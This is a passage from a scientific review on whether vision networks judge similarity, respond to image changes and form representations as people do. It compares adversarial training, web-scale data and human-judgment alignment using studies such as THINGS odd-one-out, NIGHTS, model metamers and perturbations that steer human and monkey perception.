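A direct test could use the ordinary and robust ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained, since these differ only in their adversarial training. Researchers would show each network the same images at several levels of blur and measure shape accuracy and error consistency. If adversarial training mainly works as a learned blur, the ordinary network should gain more from blurring and catch up with the robust ones. If the robust networks gain just as much, their advantage must come from something else.

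## Which models judge similarity as people do?

People can judge how alike images are in at least two ways. Similarity of meaning depends on what the images show, so most people would group a cat with a dog and leave out a candelabra. Perceptual similarity depends on how the images look, as when people choose which of two distorted copies is closer to the original. Web-scale models are better at judging similarity of meaning, but adversarial training has improved models' judgments of perceptual similarity.

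### How the odd-one-out task works

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In its odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three different kinds and picks the one least like the other two, using whatever sort of likeness comes to mind. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared dozens of networks with 1.46 million of these choices, made by 5,301 people. The dataset has since grown to 4.7 million choices.

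Some triplets, such as cat, dog and candelabra, have an obvious answer, but people disagree on others, such as knife, table and candelabra. To measure this disagreement, the researchers who built the dataset collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that even a perfect model could match only 67.2% of people's individual answers (the noise ceiling), compared with 33.3% for guessing.

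A network cannot be asked for its opinion, so researchers compare its representations of the three images, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The pair with the highest cosine counts as the most similar, and the third image is the model's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the person's.

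Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for how animal-like the object is and one for how dark the background is. The cat is (2, 4), the dog is (2, 0) and the candelabra is (0, 4). The cat and the candelabra have the highest cosine similarity because both have dark backgrounds, so the dog is the model's odd one out.

This representation contains what it needs for the human answer but gives the background too much weight. A linear probe can correct the weighting. It multiplies each representation by a matrix *W*, which researchers fit to people's choices, and then turns the new similarities into probabilities:

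$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}, \qquad S_{ij} = (Wx_i)^\top (Wx_j)$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that images *a* and *b* are the most similar pair among *i*, *j* and *k*. If *W* keeps the first number and divides the second by four, the example changes as follows:

| Pair | Cosine before the probe | *S* after the probe | Probability of being the closest pair |
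|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.45 | 4 | 93.6% |
| Cat and candelabra | 0.89 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Dog and candelabra | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested each probe on objects that were not in its training data, so memorising answers would not help. But a score after probing depends partly on the roughly 433,000 human choices used to fit the probe, and it measures what a model's representation contains rather than how the model would judge similarity without the probe.

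### Accuracy matters little, data and objective matter more

A network's ImageNet accuracy barely predicts its odd-one-out accuracy. The correlation across all the networks was 0.099 before probing and 0.222 after it. The triplet format does not explain this weak correlation, because ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.70 with performance on triplets built from the category labels of the CIFAR-100 dataset.

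| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy after probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.1% | 47.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 84.1% | 52.4% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, best objective | ImageNet | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| CLIP, smallest ResNet | 400 million captioned images | 73.3% | 59.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned images | 83.9% | 60.6% |
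| CLIP, largest ResNet | 400 million captioned images | 83.6% | 61.1% |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT, 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 61.2% |
| BASIC-L | 6.6 billion images, with text | 89.5% | 61.2% |

AlexNet, a network from the early 2010s, matches human similarity judgments better than two far more accurate successors. The best network trained on ImageNet gets 69% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, and the best web-scale models get 82% of the way.

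Architecture made little difference when the training objective stayed the same. Sixteen convolutional networks trained with the same objective had ImageNet accuracies from 72% to 81%, but after probing they all scored between 55.0% and 56.1% on THINGS. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives varied much more, from 49.9% to 56.7%.

Some of that variation appears among networks that learn without labels. SimCLR and MoCo, which learn to represent altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently, scored about 56%. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which do not contrast different images in this way, scored 50.5%, although they were more accurate on ImageNet.

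Research on faces supports the same conclusion. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks, using judgments from 864 people. The networks trained to identify faces, classify objects or infer the causes of a face's appearance matched people's judgments most reliably, and training on natural images usually beat training on synthetic ones. The study used pairs of faces designed to make the networks' predictions differ, because networks often make similar predictions for randomly chosen faces. THINGS triplets are chosen at random, so they may also hide differences between networks.

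Web-scale data helped even when the architecture was old. CLIP's smallest ResNet scored three points higher than the best ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The convolutional versions of CLIP did poorly on the measure of errors shared with people, but they matched the transformer versions on similarity judgments. Captions do not seem essential, since the model trained on JFT's category labels did as well as the image-text models.

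Without the probe, the advantage of scale is much less consistent. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 46.7%, below AlexNet's 50.5%, while the JFT model scored 53.9%, about one point above the best ResNet-50. Web-scale training therefore puts more of the relevant information into a representation, but does not reliably give that information the weight that people give it.

The average also hides differences between concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets with VICE, a statistical model of people's choices that describes objects along 45 dimensions, such as being an animal or being related to sport. Networks generally did well on food and animals but badly on sports equipment and royal objects. Web-scale models did far better than the others on sport. On triplets where people's choices are very predictable, these models made almost no errors even without a probe, while ImageNet networks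 still made many.

### Has the benefit of scale levelled off?

The web-scale models' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their scores after probing all fell between about 60% and 61.5%. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that adding more images was unlikely to close the gap to the ceiling. The models also differed in design and objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Network size may help slightly, since CLIP's ResNets improved with each increase in size, gaining 1.2 points in total.

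Noise in people's answers explains at most part of the remaining gap. VICE matches about 64% of choices, so a better description of the objects is possible. But VICE learns directly from people's choices and cannot process an image it has no choices for, so it is only partly comparable to a vision model.

Some of the gap may come from the comparison rule. A fixed cosine gives two images the same similarity whatever other images are shown, but people's judgments depend on those other images. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) used trials in which people chose two images out of eight, and let a model's similarities depend on the other images in the trial. For a version of DINOv2 already adjusted to human judgments, this raised odd-one-out accuracy from 59.8% to 68.7%. The gain may be smaller on THINGS, where the only context is the third image.

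Results from newer multimodal models raise some doubt about a plateau. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models and included THINGS triplets among its four tasks. CLIP was the best of the 15 image encoders, but ten of the 23 closed models, which answer questions in words, scored higher. None of the seven open vision-language models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, clearly beat guessing. These scores measure agreement with the most common human choice, so they are not comparable with the percentages above.

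The closed models' lead is hard to attribute to better vision. These models received all three photographs in one numbered picture and could use anything they had learned about the objects, while the encoders processed each photograph separately. The rankings also changed with the kind of similarity. DINOv2 was the best encoder at choosing the odd colour out of three but only average at choosing the odd object.

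### Few direct tests of robust models

Almost none of this research tests adversarially trained models. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 study lists none. The clearest direct test comes from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They took a convolutional CLIP trained on 2 billion images and made two robust versions by training it further on adversarially altered ImageNet photographs. One version was trained to preserve CLIP's original representations, and the other to predict ImageNet's labels.

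On THINGS, without a probe, the ordinary CLIP scored 50.7%, the version that preserved its representations 51.2%, and the version trained on labels 48.1%. A half-point gain in one model is too small to count as an improvement. The 2.6-point loss suggests that further training on ImageNet's categories can damage what CLIP learned about meaning from the web, although the attacks used in training may also have contributed.

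This experiment tests only whether adversarial training adds anything to scale. To test whether it can replace scale, researchers could run the THINGS task on ordinary and robust ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. They would need to report scores both before and after probing, since a robust network might weight the same information differently than an ordinary one would.

A high score on another test, such as shape bias or error consistency, is weak evidence that a robust network judges similarity as people do. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) correlated several measures of human-likeness across 42 models. They found that odd-one-out accuracy agreed more with measures of the early visual area V1 than with other measures of behaviour.

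Resistance to attack is also a poor guide to human-likeness in general. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 models on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. Average behavioural scores explained only 7.1% of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones. The tendency to classify cue-conflict images by shape was among the few measures that clearly rose with robustness.

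Recordings from monkeys also give no reason to expect a large benefit from adversarial training. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks strongly resembled one another, with a correlation of 0.69, but were no closer than other networks to V4 and IT, two later visual areas. This concerns monkeys' brains rather than people's judgments, but V4 and IT are more relevant to recognising objects than V1, where robust networks have shown a closer match.

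### What human judgments add to scale

If web-scale training captures the right information but weights it wrongly, a small amount of human data might correct the weighting. The linear probe, fitted to human similarity judgments from THINGS, does this but makes the representation worse for other tasks. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) checked whether each ImageNet photograph kept its nearest neighbour after this transformation. In a CLIP transformer, only 12.2% did. The transformation arranged broad categories more as people do but scrambled finer relations, such as which dogs look most alike.

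They therefore added a second goal to the training:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\|W - cI\|^2$$

The first term rewards agreement with people's choices. The second penalises changes to which images are close together, and the third keeps *W* near a plain rescaling of the original representation. Here *c* is the average of *W*'s diagonal entries, and *I* is the identity matrix. The settings α and λ control the balance. With this method, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was only slightly lower.

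Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further by changing the networks themselves. They first adjusted a large model to imitate people's choices in THINGS and their uncertainty about them. They then used this model to sort ImageNet photographs into meaningful groups, draw new triplets from those groups and estimate how people would answer. Finally, they trained other models to reproduce the estimates, a method they call AligNet.

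The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on THINGS, only slightly more than the 61.2% that the best web-scale models reached with an ordinary probe. Human supervision still left a gap to the ceiling. Its main benefit was transferring the teacher's human-like organisation to models that lacked it.

To see where that helped, the researchers collected a new set of judgments called Levels. Some of its triplets show objects from broadly different categories, some show objects within one category, and others test where a category ends.

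| Type of triplet | Original models | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models recognised category boundaries well. They were weakest on broad relations, such as the fact that dogs and fish are both animals. One ordinary transformer represented lizards as close to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After AligNet training, it represented lizards as close to other animals.

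The aligned models' scores above the human level do not mean that they judge similarity better than people do. As with error consistency, a model can agree with people more than they agree with one another. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) calculates the chance that two random people agree by squaring each image's share of the votes and adding the results. If the votes split 60%, 30% and 10%, two people agree 46% of the time, but a model that always picks the most popular image agrees with 60% of people. Levels uses the majority's choice as the right answer, so a model can score even higher.

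The aligned models' uncertainty also became more human-like. For broad categories, the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer. After alignment with AligNet, the correlation was about 0.5.

Scale and language did not improve results as much as alignment did. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two multimodal language models from Google, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models on Levels, but did clearly worse than the aligned ones. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the result does not show how much scale can help now.

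AligNet training also improved 32 of 40 results in tests where a model had to learn each category from a single example. It raised accuracy by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks often misclassify them.

### Which copy looks closer to the original?

To test perceptual similarity, researchers show a person a reference image and two variants, and ask which variant is closer to the reference. Croce and colleagues used two datasets of these choices. NIGHTS has detailed synthetic images that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of objects. BAPPS has small patches of photographs altered by distortions or by image-processing programs. A model's choice is the variant with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. Random guessing would match the person's choice half the time.

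| Model | NIGHTS, ordinary | NIGHTS, robust | BAPPS, ordinary | BAPPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6–92.3% | 68.2% | 74.0–74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6–91.9% | 68.3% | 74.0–74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.0–91.1% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2–89.1% | 65.6% | 73.2–74.0% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 88.4% | 67.2% | 73.5% |

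The ranges cover the two methods of making CLIP robust. Adversarial training improved every model on both collections, although the gain for DINO on NIGHTS was small. The robust CLIP models lost accuracy at naming objects, as adversarially trained models usually do.

Scale by itself did not help here. DINO, which learned from ImageNet without labels, beat every ordinary CLIP model and its successor, DINOv2, which was trained on far more data. The largest CLIP model did worst. These models differ in more than scale, but the results differ greatly from those on THINGS.

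The gain probably comes from the attacks rather than from the extra training on ImageNet. One of the two methods trains CLIP to give an attacked photograph the same representation that the original CLIP gave the clean version. Without attacks, this training would leave CLIP unchanged, because its output would already match the target. Random noise might bring some of the same benefit, so the result does not prove that the changes must be worst-case.

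The robust models' gain cannot come entirely from ignoring the finest detail either. The BAPPS patches were only 64 pixels wide before Croce and colleagues enlarged them, so they had very little fine detail to ignore, yet the robust models still did better. Their advantage also depended on the type of distortion. For the convolutional CLIP, it was about ten points on images that a program had recoloured or deblurred, but under one point on traditional distortions such as noise and blur.

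Ordinary CLIP contains most of the information needed for NIGHTS. After Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the convolutional models on people's NIGHTS choices, the ordinary version scored 95.4% and the robust versions scored 95.3% and 95.0%. On BAPPS, which was not used in fine-tuning, the robust versions kept a lead of more than three points. Adversarial training therefore seems to provide some of the benefit of training on human judgments without using any, and its benefit carries over better to new distortions.

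Adversarial training also makes a model's similarity judgments more resistant to attack. When Croce and colleagues attacked the reference images with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary convolutional CLIP chose the wrong variant every time, while the robust versions were still right on 74% and 82% of NIGHTS trials. People would hardly notice such changes, so the robust versions are much more human-like in this respect, which scores on clean images don't measure.

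Getting better at judging perceptual similarity can make a model worse at judging similarity of meaning. The robust CLIP with the highest score on NIGHTS was the one whose score fell on THINGS. DreamSim, which combines three models fine-tuned on NIGHTS, scored 96.2% there but only 47.5% on THINGS, below ordinary CLIP.

### How CLIP changes during training

A similar conflict appears while CLIP learns. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one CLIP transformer from its random starting state through 65 rounds of training. At each stage, they measured the similarity between original pictures and distorted copies in TID2013 and correlated it with the dataset's human ratings of image quality.

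The match between CLIP's similarity judgments and people's peaked early in training and then declined, while its accuracy at naming objects kept rising. Its texture bias and sensitivity to random noise also peaked early and then declined. The researchers suggest that CLIP first learns simple local patterns, which are useful for judging distortions, and later relies more on shape and on abstract features that noise disrupts less.

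In these curves, the match with people correlated at 0.85 with texture bias and at 0.84 with noise sensitivity. These correlations don't show a shared cause, because any two measures that rise early and then fall will correlate, and all the curves come from one training run. The study measured noise sensitivity as the loss of accuracy under random noise, so it does not show that CLIP became resistant to adversarial attack.

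A model can rely less on texture without getting worse at judging perceptual similarity. Adversarial training usually increases the share of shape choices on cue-conflict images, and it improved CLIP's judgments on NIGHTS and BAPPS. However, those datasets test different distortions from TID2013. Testing the adversarially trained CLIP models on TID2013 would show whether adversarial training restores what CLIP loses during ordinary training or improves something else.

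## Do images synthesised from robust models make more sense to people?

All the comparisons so far used pictures that people had chosen or designed. A model can do well on those pictures and still respond to patterns that nobody thought to test. Researchers can look for such patterns by using the model to generate an image and showing it to people.

Researchers can reveal something that a model ignores and people don't by making an image that looks nothing like a photograph but has the same effect on the model. They can also reveal something the model responds to by finding a small change to a photograph that affects the model strongly. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues made both kinds of image to support their idea that adversarial training acts as a human prior, but they judged the results by eye. In later experiments, people who had not seen the originals said what the images showed.

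### How researchers make a metamer

In colour science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical because they affect the eye's receptors in the same way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthesised image that produces almost the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network.

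If one stage of a network recorded only the average brightness of each quarter of an image, a photograph of a dog would have countless metamers at that stage, including four plain grey squares in which nobody would see a dog. If the stage recorded every pixel, the only metamer would be the photograph itself. Real stages fall between these extremes, and later ones usually discard more.

To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a photograph's activations, the numbers that the network's units produce, at the chosen stage. They then gave the network an image of random noise and measured how far its activations were from the photograph's:

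$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

Here *A* stands for the photograph's activations and *A*′ for those of the new image. They changed the noise's pixels in 24,000 small steps to shrink this number, while keeping the network's parameters fixed. The method resembles an adversarial attack, except that the goal is to keep the network's response the same while the image can change by any amount.

Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so an image that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at every later one. If the network labels the photograph "dog", it must label the metamer "dog" too. Feather and colleagues discarded any metamer that got a different label from its photograph, and any whose activations did not match the photograph's far more closely than the activations of randomly paired images match each other.

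The experiments used metamers of 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories. In each experiment, about 20 people recruited online saw images for 300 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons to name the category. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could rely on having seen the original. People categorised roughly 89% or more of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 6% for guessing.

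Participants name the object rather than judge whether the metamer and the photograph look the same. People notice many differences that don't matter for recognising a dog, so almost any model would fail a same-or-different test.

### Web-scale training did not help

Feather and colleagues started with five ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people could name them. People recognised fewer and fewer metamers from later stages, and by the last stages their accuracy was close to chance. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. The wrong answers followed no detectable pattern, so people did not seem to be consistently seeing some other object. As intended, the networks still classified the metamers as well as the photographs.

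The researchers then tested five models trained on larger datasets, including CLIP and SWSL models and vision transformers. Recognition declined in the same way for all five. CLIP and SWSL were trained at web scale, so this is direct evidence that such training did not replace adversarial training on this test. CLIP made the most human-like errors in the 2021 benchmark, yet in its late stages an image that people cannot name can have almost the same representation as a photograph.

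Accuracy on unusual images, the clearest benefit of web-scale training, also does not predict how recognisable a model's metamers are. Across 26 models, Feather and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation (−0.17) between the recognisability of metamers from the final stage and accuracy on Geirhos and colleagues' altered images. They found almost the same result with ImageNet-C, the older test of common distortions.

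Networks trained without labels produced late-stage metamers that were about as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks, although some did better at intermediate stages. Training on restyled photographs, which makes networks choose shape over texture on cue-conflict images, brought no improvement either. A network with a strong shape bias can therefore still represent a noise-like image as a dog.

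These models are several years old, and no later study appears to have repeated the naming task with the largest current image-text models. Newer models could do better, but the results so far give little reason to expect that extra data alone would improve performance.

### What adversarial training changed

It was not obvious that adversarial training would make synthesised images more recognisable to people. It teaches a network to give the same answer to images that look the same to people, but the network can still give that answer to images that look completely different. A network could therefore resist every attack within the perturbation budget and still classify noise as a dog.

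Adversarial training made synthesised images much easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues tested robust versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet with several perturbation budgets, and every one produced significantly more recognisable metamers than the ordinary version of the same network. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not bring this benefit, so the perturbations had to be designed to fool the network.

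The larger-data models included an SWSL ResNet-50, so the two approaches can be compared within one architecture. Metamers from its late layers were close to unrecognisable despite training on 940 million images, while adversarial training on ImageNet alone made a ResNet-50's metamers clearly easier to name. Different people judged the two sets of images, and the researchers did not test this difference directly. The order was reversed for out-of-distribution accuracy, where the SWSL model was well ahead.

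The robust networks did not fully pass the test, because people still recognised their late-layer metamers less often than photographs. Having people choose among 16 icons probably inflates the recognition scores, since they can rule out some of the options even when an image is badly distorted.

Adversarial training made a network's metamers clearly more recognisable to people, but the gain did not reliably increase with the network's resistance to attack. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack had no significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were (0.31).

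### Is blur enough to explain the gain?

Robust networks' metamers look less noisy than those of ordinary networks, so the robust networks' advantage might come from ignoring fine detail, as with some of the gains in shape bias and error consistency. Feather and colleagues tested a version of this idea by generating metamers from an ordinary AlexNet with an added penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The smoother images were easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

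They also tried building a kind of blur into AlexNet, which repeatedly shrinks its internal maps of the image. Any fine detail left when a map shrinks can turn into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing, like the ripples that appear when a camera films a striped shirt. Filtering out fine detail before each reduction made metamers from the network's intermediate stages much easier to recognise, but those from the final stages improved little.

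An AlexNet with reduced aliasing resisted attacks as well as another AlexNet whose first layers imitate the brain's early visual area V1 and add random noise during training. Both were more resistant than the standard version, but the network with less aliasing had far more recognisable metamers. This supports the idea that handling fine detail properly makes metamers more recognisable, separately from resistance to attack. However, neither smoothing the image nor filtering inside the network reproduced the full effect of adversarial training.

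### Quirks that other networks do not share

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks. The other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50. They did much better with metamers from adversarially trained ResNet-50s, even though most of these other networks had no adversarial training themselves. Across all the stages and models tested, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

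An ordinary network therefore seems to be insensitive to many differences that both people and other networks detect. Adversarial training removes some of these quirks. The data fit this modest claim better than the claim that adversarial training teaches a network to see as people do, because robust metamers are more recognisable to other networks as well as to people.

If the problem is the quirks of individual networks, combining several ordinary networks should also help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by making one image match a photograph in several networks at once. Their method cycles repeatedly through the networks, adjusting the image to suit each one for ten steps at a time.

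Late-layer metamers from a single convolutional network were unrecognisable, but those from a group of four ordinary convolutional networks were recognisable. Groups of robust convolutional networks produced especially clear and natural-looking images. Groups of ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable images. The paper describes the images from robust transformers as natural-looking but gives conflicting accounts of how recognisable they are.

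Lukas and colleagues judged the images with other networks and with formulas for image quality, but not with people. Feather and colleagues' results suggest that networks can often stand in for people, but those results came from metamers of single networks. An image optimised on four convolutional networks might be easy for other convolutional networks to recognise because of quirks they all share. All the networks in the groups were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a group of web-scale models would produce images that people recognise.

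### Changing what people report seeing

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50s to design small changes to photographs and tested whether people would then report seeing a different animal. This method tests what a network responds to, whereas metamers test what it ignores.

One study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with robust versions trained at l2 perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10. It used each network to alter photographs, pushing that network's classification either away from the original category or towards a chosen one. In online tests, 119 people saw images for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

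The largest changes in the main comparison had an l2 size of 30, ten times the budget of 3 used in training. Spread evenly, a change of size 30 would shift each colour value by about 20 steps. Such changes can be visible, but they count as small because two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and random changes of size 30 do not stop people from recognising the object.

| Source of the change, at size 30 | Answers other than the original animal | Answers naming the chosen animal |
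|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, budget 3 | About 90% | About 60% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Little effect | No effect |
| Blending in photographs of the chosen animal | – | No effect |
| Guessing among nine categories | 89% | 11% |

Random guessing would miss the original animal 89% of the time, so people who missed it 90% of the time chose it about as often as they would by chance. The changes to the images had much the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain the effect.

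The 60% success rate for chosen animals is more informative, because spoiling a picture is easier than making it look like something specific. Mixing in a photograph of the chosen animal had no effect at this size, so the changes generated with the robust network must be a more efficient way to make the image look like that animal. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on random noise (70%), although some of the images made from noise were unconvincing.

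For a given size of image change, the network trained at a budget of 3 had the greatest effect on people. The network trained at a budget of 10 had slightly less effect, and the one trained at a budget of 1 had much less. This fits the earlier finding that gradients align best with human perception at an intermediate level of robustness. Networks trained with an l-infinity budget also had a significantly weaker effect than those trained with an l2 budget. Many of the strongest recent robust models use an l-infinity budget, so they may not influence people as much as these older ResNet-50s.

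People were still less sensitive than the networks. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second robust ResNet-50 trained from a different random start. The mismatch was far greater for ordinary networks, because changes that completely fooled a network barely affected people.

However, ordinary networks can also influence people to some degree. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) cites experiments in which changes designed to fool networks systematically shifted people's choices under controlled conditions. Gaziv and colleagues describe such effects as weak. Their experiment included no web-scale models such as CLIP, so it shows what adversarial training adds to a ResNet-50 but not whether CLIP could steer people too.

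### Steering neurons

Experiments on monkeys show that the effect extends to activity in the brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, developed a way to design small image changes that disrupt the responses of neurons. Neurons in the primate visual system were about as susceptible to such changes as units in robust networks. A good model of vision should therefore be sensitive to the same small changes as the brain, rather than respond with perfect steadiness.

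Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to use this sensitivity to control particular neurons (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025). They recorded from about ten sites in IT, a late visual area, while macaques looked at photographs, and fitted a network model to the responses overnight. The model then designed subtle changes to new photographs, meant to raise activity at one site without changing it at the others. At one site, the altered photographs produced an average of 514 spikes per second, while the unaltered ones had produced at most 294.

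In broader tests, which targeted a pattern of activity across several sites, the intended effect was about two and a half times as large as the side effects on a single image. The model predicted which patterns would be easiest to produce, but it overestimated how strongly the neurons would respond. The experiments used only one leading model, so they do not show how much of this control depends on adversarial training.

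*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust version. The method, as described in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025), uses a model fitted to a neuron to alter an image, strengthening the features the model uses and aiming for a specified level of activity. If the real neuron reaches that level, the model has probably found features that drive the neuron. Reznik and colleagues report that Prince and colleagues' 2026 study found stronger control with robust models than with ordinary ones.

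Models can predict responses to photographs well for the wrong reasons. Two features that usually occur together in photographs, such as fur and eyes, predict a neuron's activity equally well even if only one drives it. Changing one feature at a time shows which one does. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) summarise the same research in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* and say that predicting neural responses well did not guarantee being able to control them.

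Computer experiments suggest that large image-text models have the same weakness. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted 14 ordinary networks, including a convolutional CLIP, and several robust ResNet-50s to brain scans of four people. The networks predicted brain activity about equally well, but tiny changes to the images could push the ordinary networks' predictions far from their original values. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face pushed CLIP's prediction for a face-selective brain area well outside the normal range.

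BLIP2, an image-text model that works with a language model, was steadier than most ordinary networks, but the robust ResNet-50s were considerably steadier than ordinary networks in general. Image changes designed on one ordinary network often failed to affect the others. Those designed on robust networks transferred better and altered the images in meaningful ways.

McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan people viewing the altered images. They assumed that brain responses would stay steady because people could not see the changes. Guo and colleagues' results weaken that assumption, since neurons can respond strongly to small designed changes. The comparison shows that CLIP's predictions are fragile, but direct recordings would be needed to show how much of that fragility the brain does not share.

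### Do attacks hit the parts that people use?

A change that fools a model can fall on the object or on the background. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Alignment* that as models improve, successful attacks generally move away from the features people rely on. If the models were coming to rely on the same features as people, the attacks should move towards those features.

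They attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, looking for the smallest change to each photograph that would alter the network's answer. They compared the location of each change with a map of the parts people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The maps came from ClickMe, a large project that collected this information from volunteers. A positive correlation means the attack concentrated on parts people use, and a negative one means it tended to fall elsewhere.

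Across the networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated negatively with this match to people (−0.53). MixNet-L, which is 79% accurate, had an average match of 0.38, while EVA, a giant transformer with 90% accuracy, averaged −0.15. Larger changes were needed to fool the more accurate networks, but those changes were less likely to affect the features that people rely on.

This finding is about accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about scale. The version of EVA in the study was pretrained on about 30 million images, well short of web scale. Transformers also had a worse match than convolutional networks on average, and many of the most accurate models are transformers, so architecture could explain part of the trend. Still, the result does not support the idea that a model's weak points become more human-like as it improves.

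Robust ResNet-50s were a partial exception to the trade-off. Fooling them required large changes to an image, and those changes moderately matched people's maps, but the networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs. In the examples that Linsley and colleagues show, attacks on these networks still altered the background at least as much as the object.

That does not necessarily conflict with the robust ResNet-50s' ability to change what people see, because Linsley and colleagues used the smallest change that would fool the network, while Gaziv and colleagues allowed much larger changes and measured their effect on people. A location map also cannot show whether a change looks like anything. Noise on a dog's face would score well even if nobody mistook the dog for a cat, and a convincing bird drawn in the background would score badly.

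The best match came from training on human data. The neural harmonizer, a training method, penalises a network when the pixels that most affect its answer differ from those that people marked as important. Attacks on networks trained this way concentrated on features such as a monkey's face. A harmonised ResNet-50 was also 14 points more accurate than an adversarially trained one, although a smaller change could fool it. The training and the test used the same kind of map of the pixels people found important, so a high score was partly expected. The result still shows that a network can learn to rely on these features without losing accuracy, which neither greater accuracy nor adversarial training had achieved.

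### Overlap is not the same as a shared representation

These results are still open to Reznik and colleagues' objection that a partial overlap between model and person could produce them. An experiment that starts from a model's own features tests whether people respond to them, but it can't reveal features that people use and the model lacks. A model that had learned only a few reliable ways to make an animal look like a bird could steer people towards "bird" and still misjudge most unusual birds.

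Gaziv and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that robust networks find every small change that would affect people, or that every change found this way will work. People did not name the chosen animal in about 40% of their answers to the targeted images. The metamer test has a similar limit. A program that only copied its input would recognise nothing, but it would pass perfectly because its only metamer would be the original photograph.

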